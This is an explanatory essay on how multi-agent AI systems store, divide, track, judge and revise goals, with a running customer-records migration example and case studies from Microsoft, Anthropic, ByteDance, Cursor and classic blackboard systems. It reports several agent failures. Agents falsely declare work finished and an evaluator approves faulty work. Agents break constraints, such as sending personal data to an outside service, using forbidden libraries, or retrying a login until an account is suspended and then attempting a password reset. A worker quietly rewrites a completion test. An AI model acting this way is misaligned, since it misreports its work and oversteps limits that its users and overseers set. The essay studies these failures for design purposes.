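# Who holds the goals of a system built from many AI agents

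## What does it mean for a system of agents to hold a goal?

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on one job and run on common software. Organisations build such systems when a job is too large for one agent, or when its parts call for different tools and instructions. A person gives the system a goal, which must then be stored somewhere as text or data, along with a plan for reaching it and a record of progress. Some person or component also needs the right to change the goal and to declare the work finished. Designers have four main places to put the goal: with one agent that instructs the others, in a store that every agent can read and write, with all the agents jointly, or in the ordinary software that runs them. Holding a goal, in this sense, depends on where the goal is stored, which components read it, and who may edit it, and does not require a machine to wish or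 intend anything.

Suppose a shop asks a group of agents to move its 40,000 customer records to a new system by Friday. No personal data may leave the company's servers, and the work is done when every record in the new system matches its original. The *goal* is the outcome the shop wants, which is to have its records in the new system. The ban on data leaving the servers is a *constraint*, something that must stay true while the agents pursue the goal. Friday is the *deadline*. The record-by-record comparison is the *completion test*, which decides whether the system has met the goal. The *progress record* is the stored account of what is done, under way, blocked or abandoned. On Wednesday evening it might list 26,000 records as done, 500 as under way, 1,200 as blocked by malformed addresses and 12,300 as untouched. The plan, such as moving the records in alphabetical batches of 1,000, is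 separate from all of these, and the agents can discard it without changing anything the shop asked for.

OpenAI advises users of its coding agent, Codex, to specify much the same parts. They should name one objective and one stopping condition, say what Codex must leave alone, define the commands or files that prove progress, and have the agent keep a short log. The parts should be written down separately because one can be satisfied while another is not. If an agent sends the 1,200 malformed addresses to an outside correction service, the records may all match by Thursday. The completion test would then pass even though the agents had broken the constraint, and inspecting the finished database would not reveal the violation.

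### What an agent keeps and what it loses

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It has "no memory between calls, and no loop", according to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An *agent* is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act on instructions over many steps. The software sends the model its instructions and a list of tools. The model outputs a request, such as reading a hundred records. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again.

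That software is the *runtime*, which engineers often call a harness. It starts the agents, stores their state and passes their messages. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) sets four conditions for the term: a loop, an interface to tools, management of what the model sees, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. The last condition matters for the shop because an instruction forbidding outside services works only if the model follows it, whereas a firewall around the migration machines works either way.

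The instructions, the conversation so far, the files the model has opened and the output of its commands must all fit into its *context window*, which holds the text it can take into account in one call. When a long job produces more text than fits, the runtime usually replaces older text with a summary, a step called *compaction*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns users of its coding agent Claude Code that compaction may remove instructions given only in conversation. Claude Code then rereads the standing instructions file in the project's main folder from disk, so those instructions are not lost.

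Suppose the shop's manager tells the agent once, in the first message of a chat, to keep the records on the company's servers. After eighteen thousand records, the agent's context window fills and a summary replaces the earlier messages. The summary includes the job, the count so far and the need to repair addresses along the way, but not the instruction about the servers. The agent then finds a free address-correction service on the web and sends it a batch of records, even though every component has worked as its designers intended.

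Small design choices in the runtime determine which text stays in an agent's context window. The sample runtime in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) allots half the window to the message history. When the history outgrows that half, the code keeps the first message and deletes the oldest of the others. The user's opening request is therefore safe, but a correction sent an hour later can be deleted. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* acknowledges that discarding any text is risky, because nobody can tell in advance what a later step will need. Anthropic's hosted service keeps a complete log of each session outside the window. The agent can recover a lost instruction from this log, but something still has to prompt it to look.

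A job that runs for days also spans several sessions, and each new session starts with no memory of the earlier ones. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes how Anthropic had Claude build a web application this way from a one-line request. A later session would often see that much of the application already worked and declare the job done. To prevent this, Anthropic moved the goal out of the conversation and into a file. The first session wrote a list of more than 200 required features, each marked as failing, and a log for later sessions to read and extend.

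Better models have removed some of these faults. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early as it neared the end of its context window, but according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 does not. Even a better model, however, can't use text that the runtime has left out of its window. Somebody still has to design how the goal is stored, including what goes into it, when the agents reread it and who may edit it.

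A system with several agents has several context windows. A *planner* (also called an orchestrator, lead or supervisor) is an agent that holds the overall goal, divides it into tasks and assigns them. A *worker* carries out a task it has received or claimed. A *handoff* is the message by which one agent passes a task or a result to another. Roitman notes that some frameworks hand over the whole conversation. In Claude Code, however, a subagent works in its own window and returns only a summary. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, observe that agents working under a central orchestrator generally cannot see the full task. A worker whose handoff reads "repair these 1,200 addresses" has information about the servers only if the planner included it.

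### Five jobs

Holding a goal involves at least five jobs: stating it, dividing it into tasks, recording progress, judging completion and revising it. One component can do all five, or they can be split among several.

Stating the goal means turning a request into the text that the agents work from, and this can change the request considerably. Anthropic describes a system for building whole applications in which a planner expands a prompt of one to four sentences into a specification. The planner, which the engineer had told to be ambitious, turned a one-sentence request for a retro game maker into 16 features, including sound effects, music and an AI-assisted level designer, none of which were in the request. Without a planner, the coding agent started work without a specification and built too little. The shop's request also leaves gaps, such as whether a customer record includes past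 orders. Whoever writes the working version of the goal fills these gaps, perhaps without noticing.

The most visible job is dividing the goal into tasks, which a designer can fix in advance, a supervising agent can assign as the work proceeds, or the agents can choose themselves. Agents are bad at another job, recording progress, even though it looks routine. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a proposal for running agents on long tasks, describes the record as the requirements to satisfy, the actions completed, the files produced and the facts discovered. It reports that agents often fail to keep this record up to date, and attributes this partly to agents using the same context to do the work and to track it, which makes the record harder to follow as the history grows. Some of the recording doesn't need a model, since a short program can do things like count the rows in the shop's new database.

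Designers have found the most reason to add a separate component for judging whether work is complete. In Roitman's sample runtime, a run ends as soon as the model replies without asking for a tool, so unless a designer adds another test, the work counts as complete when the model stops. Anthropic's engineer found that agents confidently praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre, and so had a second agent, the evaluator, judge the work by clicking through the running application as a user would. Before each stretch of work, the coding agent and the evaluator agreed in writing on what "done" would mean. Their agreement for the game maker's level editor listed 27 criteria.

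The separation did not work at first. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then dismissed them and approved the work anyway. Its instructions had to be rewritten several times before its grades were reasonable. With the later model Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluator was not worth its cost on tasks that the coding agent already did reliably.

Commercial products divide this job differently. According to OpenAI, Codex's Goal mode uses one text as both the starting prompt and the completion criteria, and Codex itself uses that text to decide whether it has finished. The corresponding command in Anthropic's Claude Code has a separate, fresh model check the user's condition after every turn. For most of its test, the shop could do better than either product by using an ordinary program to compare the two databases field by field.

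Designers most easily forget to assign the job of revising the goal. Suppose the agents find that 800 of the 40,000 records are duplicates. If they merge them, the new system holds 39,200 records, and "every record matches its original" is no longer true as written. If they keep them, the shop pays to store useless copies. Either choice may be right, and the shop's manager would probably want to decide. A worker that merges the duplicates and counts matches against the shorter list without telling anyone has revised the completion test. When such changes happen without anyone deciding on them, the system moves away from its original goal, which is called *goal drift*.

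### Storing a goal and having the right to change it

A component can store a goal without having any authority over it. *Codex CLI /goal* (2026) describes a design in which the runtime stores the goal's text and the model can read it at any time. The model can create a goal only if none exists, so it cannot silently replace the user's. It can also mark the goal complete, provided it gives its reasoning. Only the user can revise, pause, resume or clear the goal, or set its budget. Under these rules, a bug in the model's reasoning could end the work too early, but it could not rewrite the objective.

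Many systems are less strict, often by accident. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets an agent create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions, which helps an agent that would otherwise retain nothing from earlier sessions. If the shop's constraint on where personal data may go is stored in one of those files, any agent that tidies its notes can delete it. The file permissions give the agent control over the constraint, although nobody decided it should have it.

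Authority can also fail when a person has the right to change a goal but the change doesn't reach the agents. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University, lists among the risks of the runtime that agents may keep acting after the operator's intent has changed. Suppose that on Wednesday the shop decides to delete the records of customers who have bought nothing for seven years, rather than move them. A planner has already briefed four workers, so five context windows each hold a version of the goal, and the manager has corrected only one of them.

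### Four arrangements

The table shows who does each job when a system follows one arrangement throughout.

| Job | One planner holds the goal | A shared workspace holds it | All the agents hold it together | The runtime holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the goal | The planner, from the user's request | The user or a first agent, by writing it into the workspace | Each agent, from its own copy of the request | The user, in a field or file that agents cannot overwrite |
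| Dividing it into tasks | The planner | Agents that post tasks and claim them | The agents, by negotiation | Fixed steps in the software |
| Recording progress | The planner, from workers' reports | Each agent, in the workspace | Each agent for its own part, with messages to the others | The runtime, from its log of events |
| Judging completion | The planner | Any agent with permission to close the task | The agents, by agreement | A program or separate model that the runtime starts |
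| Revising the goal | The planner, with or without asking the user | Anyone with permission to edit the entry | The agents, by agreement | The user |

Each column has parts already in use or resembles earlier designs. Planners in current systems often keep written ledgers of facts and tasks, and the *shared workspace*, a store that all agents can read and write, descends from the "blackboard" of classical AI research. Reid and colleagues sort systems partly by how goals are spread across the agents, and two of their types correspond to columns here. The central orchestrator corresponds to the first column, and the "collaborative swarm", whose members share one high-level goal and break it down collectively, corresponds to the third. They also describe networks in which a personnel agent, a finance agent and an IT agent each pursue their own standing objective. Such a network may have no overall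 goal.

Real systems mix the columns, and Reid and colleagues expect most applications to resemble one or more of their types. One reason for mixing is that no column is good at everything. Ordinary software can store a deadline perfectly and count to 40,000, but it cannot work out how to split an unfamiliar job unless a designer has already fixed the steps, so a system that keeps its goal in the runtime usually relies on an agent to divide the work. Claude Code's experimental agent teams combine three columns: a lead coordinates the other agents, all of them share a task list, and they can message each other directly. A user can add the fourth by having the runtime run a check before it accepts the work as finished. If the shop ran its migration this way, the lead would split up the records, the task list would show which agent had which batch, and the comparison program alone would determine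 whether the job was done.

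## What happens when one planner holds the goal?

Microsoft, Anthropic, ByteDance and the software company Cursor have each published a design in which one planner holds the goal. The designs differ mainly in where the planner writes its plan and how many of the five jobs, from stating the goal to revising it, the planner does itself.

### Two ledgers and a stall counter

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Microsoft's research division, describes an early example, a team of five agents that answers questions and carries out tasks on the web and in files. The Orchestrator leads the team. WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer opens documents, Coder writes programs and ComputerTerminal runs them.

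The Orchestrator runs two nested loops. The outer loop starts when a request arrives and produces the *task ledger*. The Orchestrator first lists the facts it already has, the facts it must look up, the facts it must calculate or reason out, and its educated guesses. Listing the guesses separately lets the agents use uncertain recall from the model without mistaking it for established fact. The Orchestrator then reads a description of each team member and writes a plan in plain language, naming an agent for each step. The plan is a guide that the agents don't have to follow exactly.

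The inner loop directs the individual steps. In each round, the Orchestrator creates a *progress ledger* by answering five questions: whether the request is fully satisfied, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what instruction that agent should get. If the request is not yet satisfied, the chosen agent acts, and the Orchestrator reads the result before the next round.

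The Orchestrator uses a counter to decide when to give up on a plan. The counter goes up by one each round that the team repeats itself or makes no progress. In the experiments, the Orchestrator returned to the outer loop when the count reached three. There it works out what may have gone wrong and what it has learned, updates the facts and guesses, and revises the plan. All the agents then clear their context windows, so anything the next attempt needs must be in the ledger. If the Orchestrator never judges the task complete, the run ends at a limit on time or attempts, and the Orchestrator gives its best guess.

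To measure what the ledgers contributed, the researchers replaced the orchestrator with a simpler one that only chose which agent should act next. Performance fell by 31% on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The simpler orchestrator also lacked a plan, loop detection and explicit instructions for the workers, so the drop reflects the loss of all these functions, not just the ledgers.

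The best version answered 38% of GAIA's test questions, against 92% for people. Those scores are now out of date, and the system's typical errors are more informative. The researchers had a language model sort the errors in the logs. The most common was repeating an action that had already failed, followed by marking a task complete without properly checking the result. The progress ledger has a question about each of these errors, but the Orchestrator, which directed the work, answers both itself.

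None of the five questions covers whether the team has stayed within its constraints. During development, a configuration error prevented the agents from logging in to a test website. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, and then they tried to reset the password. If the shop's agents used the outside correction service, the ledger would show this only as progress.

Microsoft has since turned the design into a product. Its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agent systems, includes "Magentic orchestration", which became stable in Python and .NET in July 2026. The developer supplies a goal, a manager agent and a set of specialists, and by default the manager uses the original paper's prompts. "Everything between the goal and the answer is the manager's call", according to Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026). The developer also sets limits,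 which in Microsoft's sample code are ten rounds, three stalls in a row and two resets, and can have a person approve the plan before work starts.

The documentation warns that nobody has tested how well the pattern works with teams other than the original one. Microsoft's *Use Magentic orchestration*, a training module, advises against the pattern when the path to the solution is fixed or when speed is the priority. Most of the shop's job has a fixed path, since a short script can copy a well-formed record. A planner is more useful for the 1,200 records that the script can't handle.

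### Saving the plan and briefing the workers

Magentic-One's Orchestrator chose one agent at a time. The research feature that Anthropic built into Claude in 2025 has a lead agent that starts several workers at once, usually three to five. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, the lead thinks through an approach before starting them and saves the plan outside its context window. It does this because the runtime cuts off the context once it passes 200,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and the plan could be in the part that is removed. But if the plan leaves out a condition from the user's request, rereading the plan will not recover that condition.

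The lead then gives each worker a brief, which Anthropic found needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. Early versions of the lead wrote short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". With that instruction, one worker looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The lead also misjudged how much effort a question needed and once started 50 workers for simple queries. Anthropic added rules of thumb to the lead's prompt: one worker and three to ten tool calls for finding a simple fact, two to four workers for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research.

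On Anthropic's internal test, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with workers running Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Some of that gain comes from using more tokens. Systems with several agents used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. Anthropic attributes the success of multi-agent systems mainly to the number of tokens they use.

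The lead in this system waits for each group of workers to finish before it continues, so it cannot redirect a worker that has gone the wrong way, and one slow search can hold up everything. In *Aime*, a design from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) address this by pairing the planner with a progress list that every agent can read. The list is a nested set of checkboxes, and each entry can include the criteria for ticking it off.

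Workers in Aime have a tool for reporting milestones or obstacles while they work. A worker on a travel-planning task might report that direct flights are fully booked, so the planner can change the plan before the worker finishes. The worker's model decides whether and when to make these reports. When it finishes, the worker sends a structured report with its task's status, a summary of what happened, and pointers to any files or records it produced. The planner uses this report to update the list.

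Shi and colleagues write the planner's step as a function. In slightly simplified form:

$$(L_{t+1}, g_{t+1}) = \text{planner}(G, L_t, H_t)$$

Here $G$ is the overall goal, $L_t$ is the current task list and $H_t$ is the history of outcomes so far. The planner produces a new list, $L_{t+1}$, and the next action, $g_{t+1}$. The goal appears only on the right-hand side, as an input, so under this function the planner can rewrite the task list at every step but cannot replace the goal. It can still misread the goal, which would show up as a list of the wrong tasks.

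Aime scored 77.6% on GAIA, against 71.5% for the best system it was compared with, and led by smaller margins on tests of software repair and web navigation. Shi and colleagues credit the planner and the other new parts for these results. They report no run without the progress list, so the scores do not show how much the list contributed.

### How Cursor arrived at a tree of planners

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried several arrangements for building a web browser from scratch. *Towards self-driving codebases* (Wilson Lin, 2026) describes how each one failed. The first was a single agent running Claude Opus 4.5. It wrote good code in small pieces but lost track of the whole, and it often stopped to announce success when the browser was far from finished.

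Lin next gave a group of agents equal roles and one shared file. Each agent could see what the others were doing, choose a task and record its choice. A lock allowed only one agent to edit the file at a time. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and twenty agents slowed to the output of one to three. According to Lin's earlier account, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), Cursor then replaced the lock with a rule that rejected any edit made from an outdated copy. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents still picked small, safe changes. None of them took on the hard parts of the browser, and work went on for long periods without progress.

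Cursor responded by dividing the roles. A planner set out the approach and the deliverables. An executor was solely responsible for carrying out the plan, and workers did the individual tasks. When the executor finished, an independent judge decided whether the work was complete or needed another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, but the design was too rigid. The slowest worker held up everyone else, and because the planner did all its planning at the start, agents that went in a bad direction could not correct course until the next round.

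Lin then removed the separate planner and let the executor plan as it went, without having to write its plan down. To prevent drift, Lin had agents rewrite their notes instead of adding to them, summarise their context when it filled up, and question their assumptions. Since agents seemed fairly good at following instructions to the end, Lin removed the judge as well.

The executor began to pause at random, stop its workers, write code itself, refuse to hand out more than a few narrow tasks and claim completion too early. Lin attributes this to overload, since the executor had nine jobs at once, including planning, research, reviewing code, merging the workers' changes and judging whether the work was done. That is plausible, but removing the judge also contributed to the early claims of completion, because no other agent was checking them.

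In the final design, a *root planner* owns all of the user's instructions and writes no code. It issues specific tasks without knowing which agent will pick them up. When part of the job is large enough to divide, the planner starts a *subplanner*, which fully owns that part and can start subplanners of its own. Each worker takes a single task, works on its own copy of the code, and knows nothing about the larger system. When it finishes, it sends one handoff to the planner that issued the task, describing what it did, its concerns, its findings and any departures from the instructions. A planner still receives handoffs after it considers its part done, and can start new work in response.

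Lin also removed the integrator, an agent that checked and merged all the changes, because hundreds of workers were queuing for it. It is less clear whether Lin kept the judge. Lin's January account of the browser project and Fortune (2026) both include judges, but the later description of the final design has none.

The browser system ran for a week without human intervention. It made 10 million tool calls and peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) per hour. Most runs peaked at several hundred agents at a time. The system produced more than a million lines of code, but Lin later conceded that the browser "fell far short of polished software". In January, Cursor still had to restart its agents periodically to counter drift.

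One of Lin's two warnings is about errors. When Cursor required every commit to be fully correct, a single typo could stall the whole system because many agents left their own tasks to fix it. Cursor therefore accepted a small, steady error rate. Lin suggests that such a system needs a final cleanup before release.

The other warning is that a system that runs for a week with hundreds of agents magnifies any vagueness in its instructions. When told to implement web standards, the agents put a lot of work into features that few people use. They also borrowed outside code libraries despite being told to build the browser from scratch, until the instructions for a later run named the libraries they must not use. Lin found that a prohibition such as "no partial implementations" worked better than a reminder to finish things. But detailed checklists led agents to give less weight to anything not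 on the list.

### When there are many planners

A tree of planners relieves the agent at the top but creates the problem that several agents now make decisions about the same product. Cursor met this problem when it asked its system to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from the program's 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the original code or the internet, and they did not know about the test suite Cursor would use to grade them. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) compares the browser system with a redesigned version on this task.

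The old system already had planners and workers, and it still fell into disorder. Some planners did not know about each other and built the same thing in different ways, while others did know and kept reversing each other's changes to the same files. In a run with the model Grok 4.5, the old system split the program into 54 packages, including three for the database query language SQL. That run had produced more than 70,000 conflicts between changes when Cursor paused it, less than two hours after it started.

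In the new version, planners must make design decisions themselves and may not give two subplanners the same question to decide. Agents record decisions in shared documents, and another agent reconciles any documents that contradict each other. A separate neutral agent settles conflicts between code changes, and several reviewers look at the work from different angles. With the same model, the new system kept to nine packages and had fewer than 1,000 conflicts.

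Cursor ran both versions with four combinations of models. After four hours, the new system passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, compared with 11% to 77% for the old one, and every run of the new system eventually passed all of them. Cursor had changed many things at once, so the comparison cannot show which change helped most. Lin suspects that the reviewers helped a great deal. The planners needed a common record of their decisions, as well as a hierarchy, to produce one coherent program.

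### The shop's records under a planner

Suppose the shop hands its migration to a root planner that keeps a ledger like Magentic-One's. On Monday the planner lists the shop's deadline, constraint and completion test as known facts. It lists the new system's address format as something to look up, and records a guess that the old addresses will fit. It gives the copying to a subplanner, which divides the records into 40 batches of 1,000.

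By Wednesday evening the workers have moved 26,000 records, and 1,200 are stuck because the guess about addresses was wrong. After three rounds without progress on them, the planner revises the plan and starts a second subplanner to repair addresses. A good brief would state the objective (1,200 corrected addresses), the output (the new fields and a list of unsolved cases), the tools (the shop's own postcode table) and the boundary (no outside services).

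Meanwhile, a worker copying records notices that some customers appear twice. Its task is only to copy, but it mentions the duplicates in its handoff, and the subplanner adds up similar notes and reports roughly 800 duplicates. The root planner, unlike the worker, has the completion test, so it can see that merging the duplicates would change that test and can ask the shop's manager whether to merge them. If the subplanner had treated the duplicates as a detail and left them out of its report, the root planner would not have known to ask.

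A manager who decides on Wednesday to drop the inactive customers only has to tell the root planner, which then has to pass the change down to the workers. In a system like Anthropic's, though, the lead cannot reach workers that are already running, so those workers would go on copying records the shop no longer wants.

Cursor's tolerance for small errors would need adjusting here. Errors in half a percent of the records would affect 200 customers, but the final comparison would find those errors and the agents could repair them before Friday. However, no cleanup pass can recall personal data that a worker has sent to an outside service.

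### Overload, relaying and dependence

The best argument for a single planner is that one agent is responsible for the hard parts. Cursor's equal agents had the same tools and could all read the same file, yet they avoided difficult work until the company made one agent responsible for the result. This is one company's engineering experience, not a controlled experiment. But the problem persisted after Cursor replaced the lock, so the lock is unlikely to be the only cause.

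A planner also saves money. The cheapest SQLite run cost $1,339, with Claude Opus 4.8 planning and Composer 2.5, a cheaper model, doing the work. The workers used the great majority of the tokens but cost only $411. A run with GPT-5.5 in both roles cost $10,565. Lin concludes that few moments in a large job need the strongest models, and that cheaper ones can follow a plan once a strong planner has settled the difficult questions.

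The most familiar weakness is overload, which can affect a planner even when it delegates all the work. *The Orchestrator's Tax*, an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, describes a session in which three delegated tasks ran in parallel and finished in about twelve minutes, instead of about twenty-five in sequence. At one point the orchestrator suggested checking on its workers. The tool it used loaded one worker's complete transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, into the orchestrator's own context, which delegation was supposed to keep free of such detail. Cursor's short written handoffs avoid this problem, and Lin believes that Cursor's system scales mainly because each agent's context stays small.

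Short handoffs make relaying riskier, however. Each level of planners that summarises for the one above can drop a fact that later matters. Anthropic compares this to a "game of telephone" and recommends that workers save large results, such as code or reports, as files and send the lead only a reference, so that the lead can open the original. This works well for finished products, but it would not have saved the 800 duplicates, because a planner opens a file only if the summary gives it a reason to.

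Dependence on the planner is harder to remove because workers follow their instructions to the end, even when the instructions are bad, as Lin observes. The first version of Cursor's browser settled on an architecture that could not grow into a full browser, and Lin traces this to the initial specification. Adding workers would not have fixed the problem. Anthropic found that small changes to the lead agent could alter the workers' behaviour unpredictably. The choice of planner also affects the workers' costs. When Claude Fable 5 replaced Opus 4.8 as the planner in the SQLite test, planning became slightly cheaper, but the workers used several times as many tokens. The total cost rose to $2,234, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* (2026).

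A designer can limit this dependence by not letting the planner decide when the work is complete. In another 2026 experiment, Cursor had one planner distribute 235 problems among workers. Each problem was to make a piece of code run faster on Nvidia chips. The planner reassigned workers based on measured results, while a single file specified the output format, rules and tests. The benchmark software timed the code and rejected any result that was faster than the chip could physically achieve.

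## What happens when the goal sits in a shared workspace?

In a shared workspace, agents write what they find where all the others can read it, so they don't have to relay every discovery through a planner. The contents of the workspace determine what happens next. The older name, *blackboard*, comes from the image of experts around a board, each adding to the solution when they could. Designers have still kept a component that chooses the next action and one that ends the work. These components have usually held much of the goal, while the board has held the partial results.

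### How Hearsay-II shared its guesses

The best-known early blackboard belonged to Hearsay-II, a 1970s program from Carnegie-Mellon University that answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) reports that the program interpreted 90% of test sentences correctly with a vocabulary of 1,011 words.

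Speech is hard to interpret because uncertainties at one level multiply at the next. If a listener cannot distinguish "till" from "tell" or "rings" from "brings", the phrase "till Bob rings" has four possible readings. Grammar might identify the right one when the sound alone cannot. Hearsay-II therefore needed several programs with different kinds of knowledge and a place to store their unfinished guesses.

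The board had seven levels. The lowest held measurements of the sound, and above it came segments, syllables, words, word sequences, phrases and finally a query for the database. Each entry was a *hypothesis*, such as that the speaker had said "Feldman" near the end of the recording. Each hypothesis had start and end times and a credibility rating from 0 to 100. Competing hypotheses about the same moment could stay on the board together.

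The programs that wrote these entries were called *knowledge sources*. Each had a condition and an action. When new segments appeared, one knowledge source proposed syllables. New syllables triggered another, which looked up words containing them and typically proposed about 50 words for each syllable position. A third rated every new or altered hypothesis. The knowledge sources reacted to changes on the board instead of calling each other, and any of them could modify a hypothesis that another had written.

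At any moment, far more actions were possible than the computer could carry out. A scheduler therefore estimated how useful each waiting action would be for recognising the whole sentence, and ran the one with the highest priority. The estimate depended on the hypotheses that had triggered the action and the changes it would probably make to the board. Another program called STOP ended the run when it found a complete sentence with a high enough rating or when the system had used up its time or memory. STOP then selected the best interpretation available.

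A few small goals did sit on the board. At the start of a run, control programs posted "goal hypotheses" that limited how many words the word-finding program would propose, and changing one of these entries could make that program run again. But the programmers had written the overall goal, finding the most credible interpretation of the sentence, into the scheduler's priority calculation and STOP's threshold, so a knowledge source could rewrite any guess on the board without changing that goal.

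### Putting the strategy on a board of its own

A strategy inside a priority formula is hard to read and hard to change during a run. BB1, which Barbara Hayes-Roth of Stanford University introduced in 1985, moved the strategy onto a second board. The *domain board* held partial solutions, as in Hearsay-II, and the *control board* held current decisions about which kinds of action to prefer. Changes on either board could trigger control knowledge sources, which wrote those decisions.

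In each cycle, BB1 carried out the chosen action, updated its list of possible actions and rated them all against the control board, then chose the action with the highest rating. If an action changed the control board, BB1 used the new criteria for its next choice.

*Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture* (Johnson and Hayes-Roth, 1987) traces these cycles in PROTEAN, which used BB1 to model the three-dimensional structure of proteins. A control program first posted the strategy of assembling one partial arrangement of the protein piece by piece. Over the next few cycles, other control programs broke this strategy down into a sub-strategy and then a *focus*, an entry that favoured any action creating a new arrangement. The scheduler used the focus to choose such an action on cycle 5, and a control program deactivated the focus on cycle 6 because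 it had served its purpose.

Later in the same run, a goal arose during the work. By cycle 27, the action with the highest rating was to fit two helices of the protein together, but the system had not yet fixed one of them in place, so a control program posted a focus that favoured actions that would fix that helix. The system fixed the helix on cycle 30, deactivated the focus on cycle 31 and carried out the postponed action on cycle 34. Anyone reading the control board on cycle 30 could have seen what the system was trying to achieve and which condition would end the effort.

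Johnson and Hayes-Roth add that BB1's ability to explain its own actions relied critically on this arrangement. Their example shows that the mechanism worked but doesn't measure how much the second board improved the results. BB1's entries used a formal vocabulary of actions, events and states, so an ordinary program could rate a proposed action against the strategy. In current systems, a planner often lists steps in plain English instead. Such a list is easier to write, but another language model usually has to judge whether an action fits it.

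The scheduler still chose every action, but now it took its criteria from the control board. This made the strategy easier to correct, and also let a program with permission to write on the board redirect the whole system.

### Agents around a board

Two research groups revived the blackboard for language models in 2025. In *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, Han and Zhang (2025) replaced the knowledge sources with agents. When a question arrives, one model writes descriptions of experts who might help. These experts join five standing agents: a planner, a critic, a conflict-resolver, a cleaner and a decider. In each round, a *control unit*, itself a language model, reads the question and the board and picks the agents to act. Each chosen agent reads the entire board and adds a message.

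Agents whose messages contradict each other can argue in a private area, then post revised messages in public. The cleaner deletes messages it considers useless or redundant. The cycle ends when the decider judges that the board contains enough for an answer, or after four rounds. The system can also have every agent propose an answer, then select the answer most similar to the rest.

Han and Zhang tested the blackboard system on six sets of questions, randomly assigning each agent one of two open models, Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen 2.5 72B. It averaged 81.7%, compared with 80.6% for ChatEval, the best of the systems with a fixed arrangement of agents, and 80.1% for a single Qwen model that reasoned step by step. The lead is small, and on the competition problems of the MATH test the single Qwen model scored higher, 76.4% to 72.8%. Random assignment explains part of that gap, since the blackboard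 system scored 78.6% when every agent used Qwen.

Han and Zhang's most useful experiment removed the control unit and let each agent decide whether to respond to the board. On three tests, accuracy changed by about half a percentage point or less. Token use rose from 4.7 million to 13.9 million on MATH and from 3.0 million to 13.3 million on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The agents could evidently judge when they had something to contribute, and the control unit mainly saved tokens by stopping the others from responding.

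The cleaner had a modest effect on accuracy. When it only marked redundant messages instead of deleting them, scores fell by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. Deleting text helps the agents focus, but an agent with that power can also remove something important from every agent's view at once.

The other group addressed the problem that a planner may have to assign work without information about each worker's knowledge. In *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025) built a system at Google for answering questions from large collections of loosely organised files. A model first sorts the files into groups by name. Each group gets its own file agent, which examines a sample of the files in advance to identify how they are laid out. Another agent searches the web.

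A main agent receives the question and writes a program to compute the answer. When it needs help, it posts a request on the blackboard without addressing it to a particular helper. Each helper checks whether its files or search tool could meet the request, and stays silent if not. If a file agent volunteers, it names the relevant files and describes how to load and process them. Helpers write their answers on a separate response board that only the main agent can read, so the helpers do not influence each other. The main agent may ignore any answer. It has at most ten actions, and the run ends when it submits its final program.

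Across three tests, this system solved between 13% and 57% more problems than the best competing method. These gains are relative, so a 13% gain would raise a success rate of 30% to about 34%. One of the competing methods had a main agent assign subtasks to named helpers. The new system also scored up to 9% higher (also relative) on a combined measure of finding the right files and leaving out the wrong ones. The comparison supports asking for volunteers when knowledge is scattered among the helpers and the main agent doesn't reliably know which helper knows what. It provides less support for a fully shared workspace, because helpers in this design never see what the others have found.

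Both groups kept control outside the board. Han and Zhang's control unit picks who acts, and their decider can end the cycle. In Google's system, a single agent keeps the question, chooses what to ask, selects among the answers and declares the work finished. The boards hold a record of progress, made up of the agents' messages, requests and replies.

### A task list that agents share

Claude Code's experimental agent teams apply the same idea to everyday software work, with a list of tasks in place of a board of hypotheses. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that a lead agent creates the tasks and the other agents, called teammates, work through them. Each task is pending, in progress or completed. If a task depends on others, the runtime prevents agents from claiming it until those are completed.

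The lead can assign a task to a teammate. Otherwise, a teammate that finishes one task takes the next that is unassigned and ready to start. Without a lock, two agents could read the list at the same moment, both find batch 17 of the shop's records free and both start copying it. Claude Code prevents this with a file lock, which makes the second agent wait while the first records its claim. The runtime handles the lock, so agents cannot forget to release it, as Cursor's agents did. The lock protects only the claim, so Anthropic warns that teammates who edit the same file will overwrite each other's work, and recommends giving each teammate different files.

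The list is accurate only if the agents keep it up to date. According to Anthropic, teammates sometimes finish a task without marking it as completed, and every task that depends on it then stays blocked. Suppose the shop's final comparison depends on 40 copying tasks. If one teammate copies its 1,000 records but does not mark the task as completed, the comparison cannot start, even though all the data has been copied. Anthropic advises the user to check whether the work is done, then correct the status by hand or have the lead prompt the teammate.

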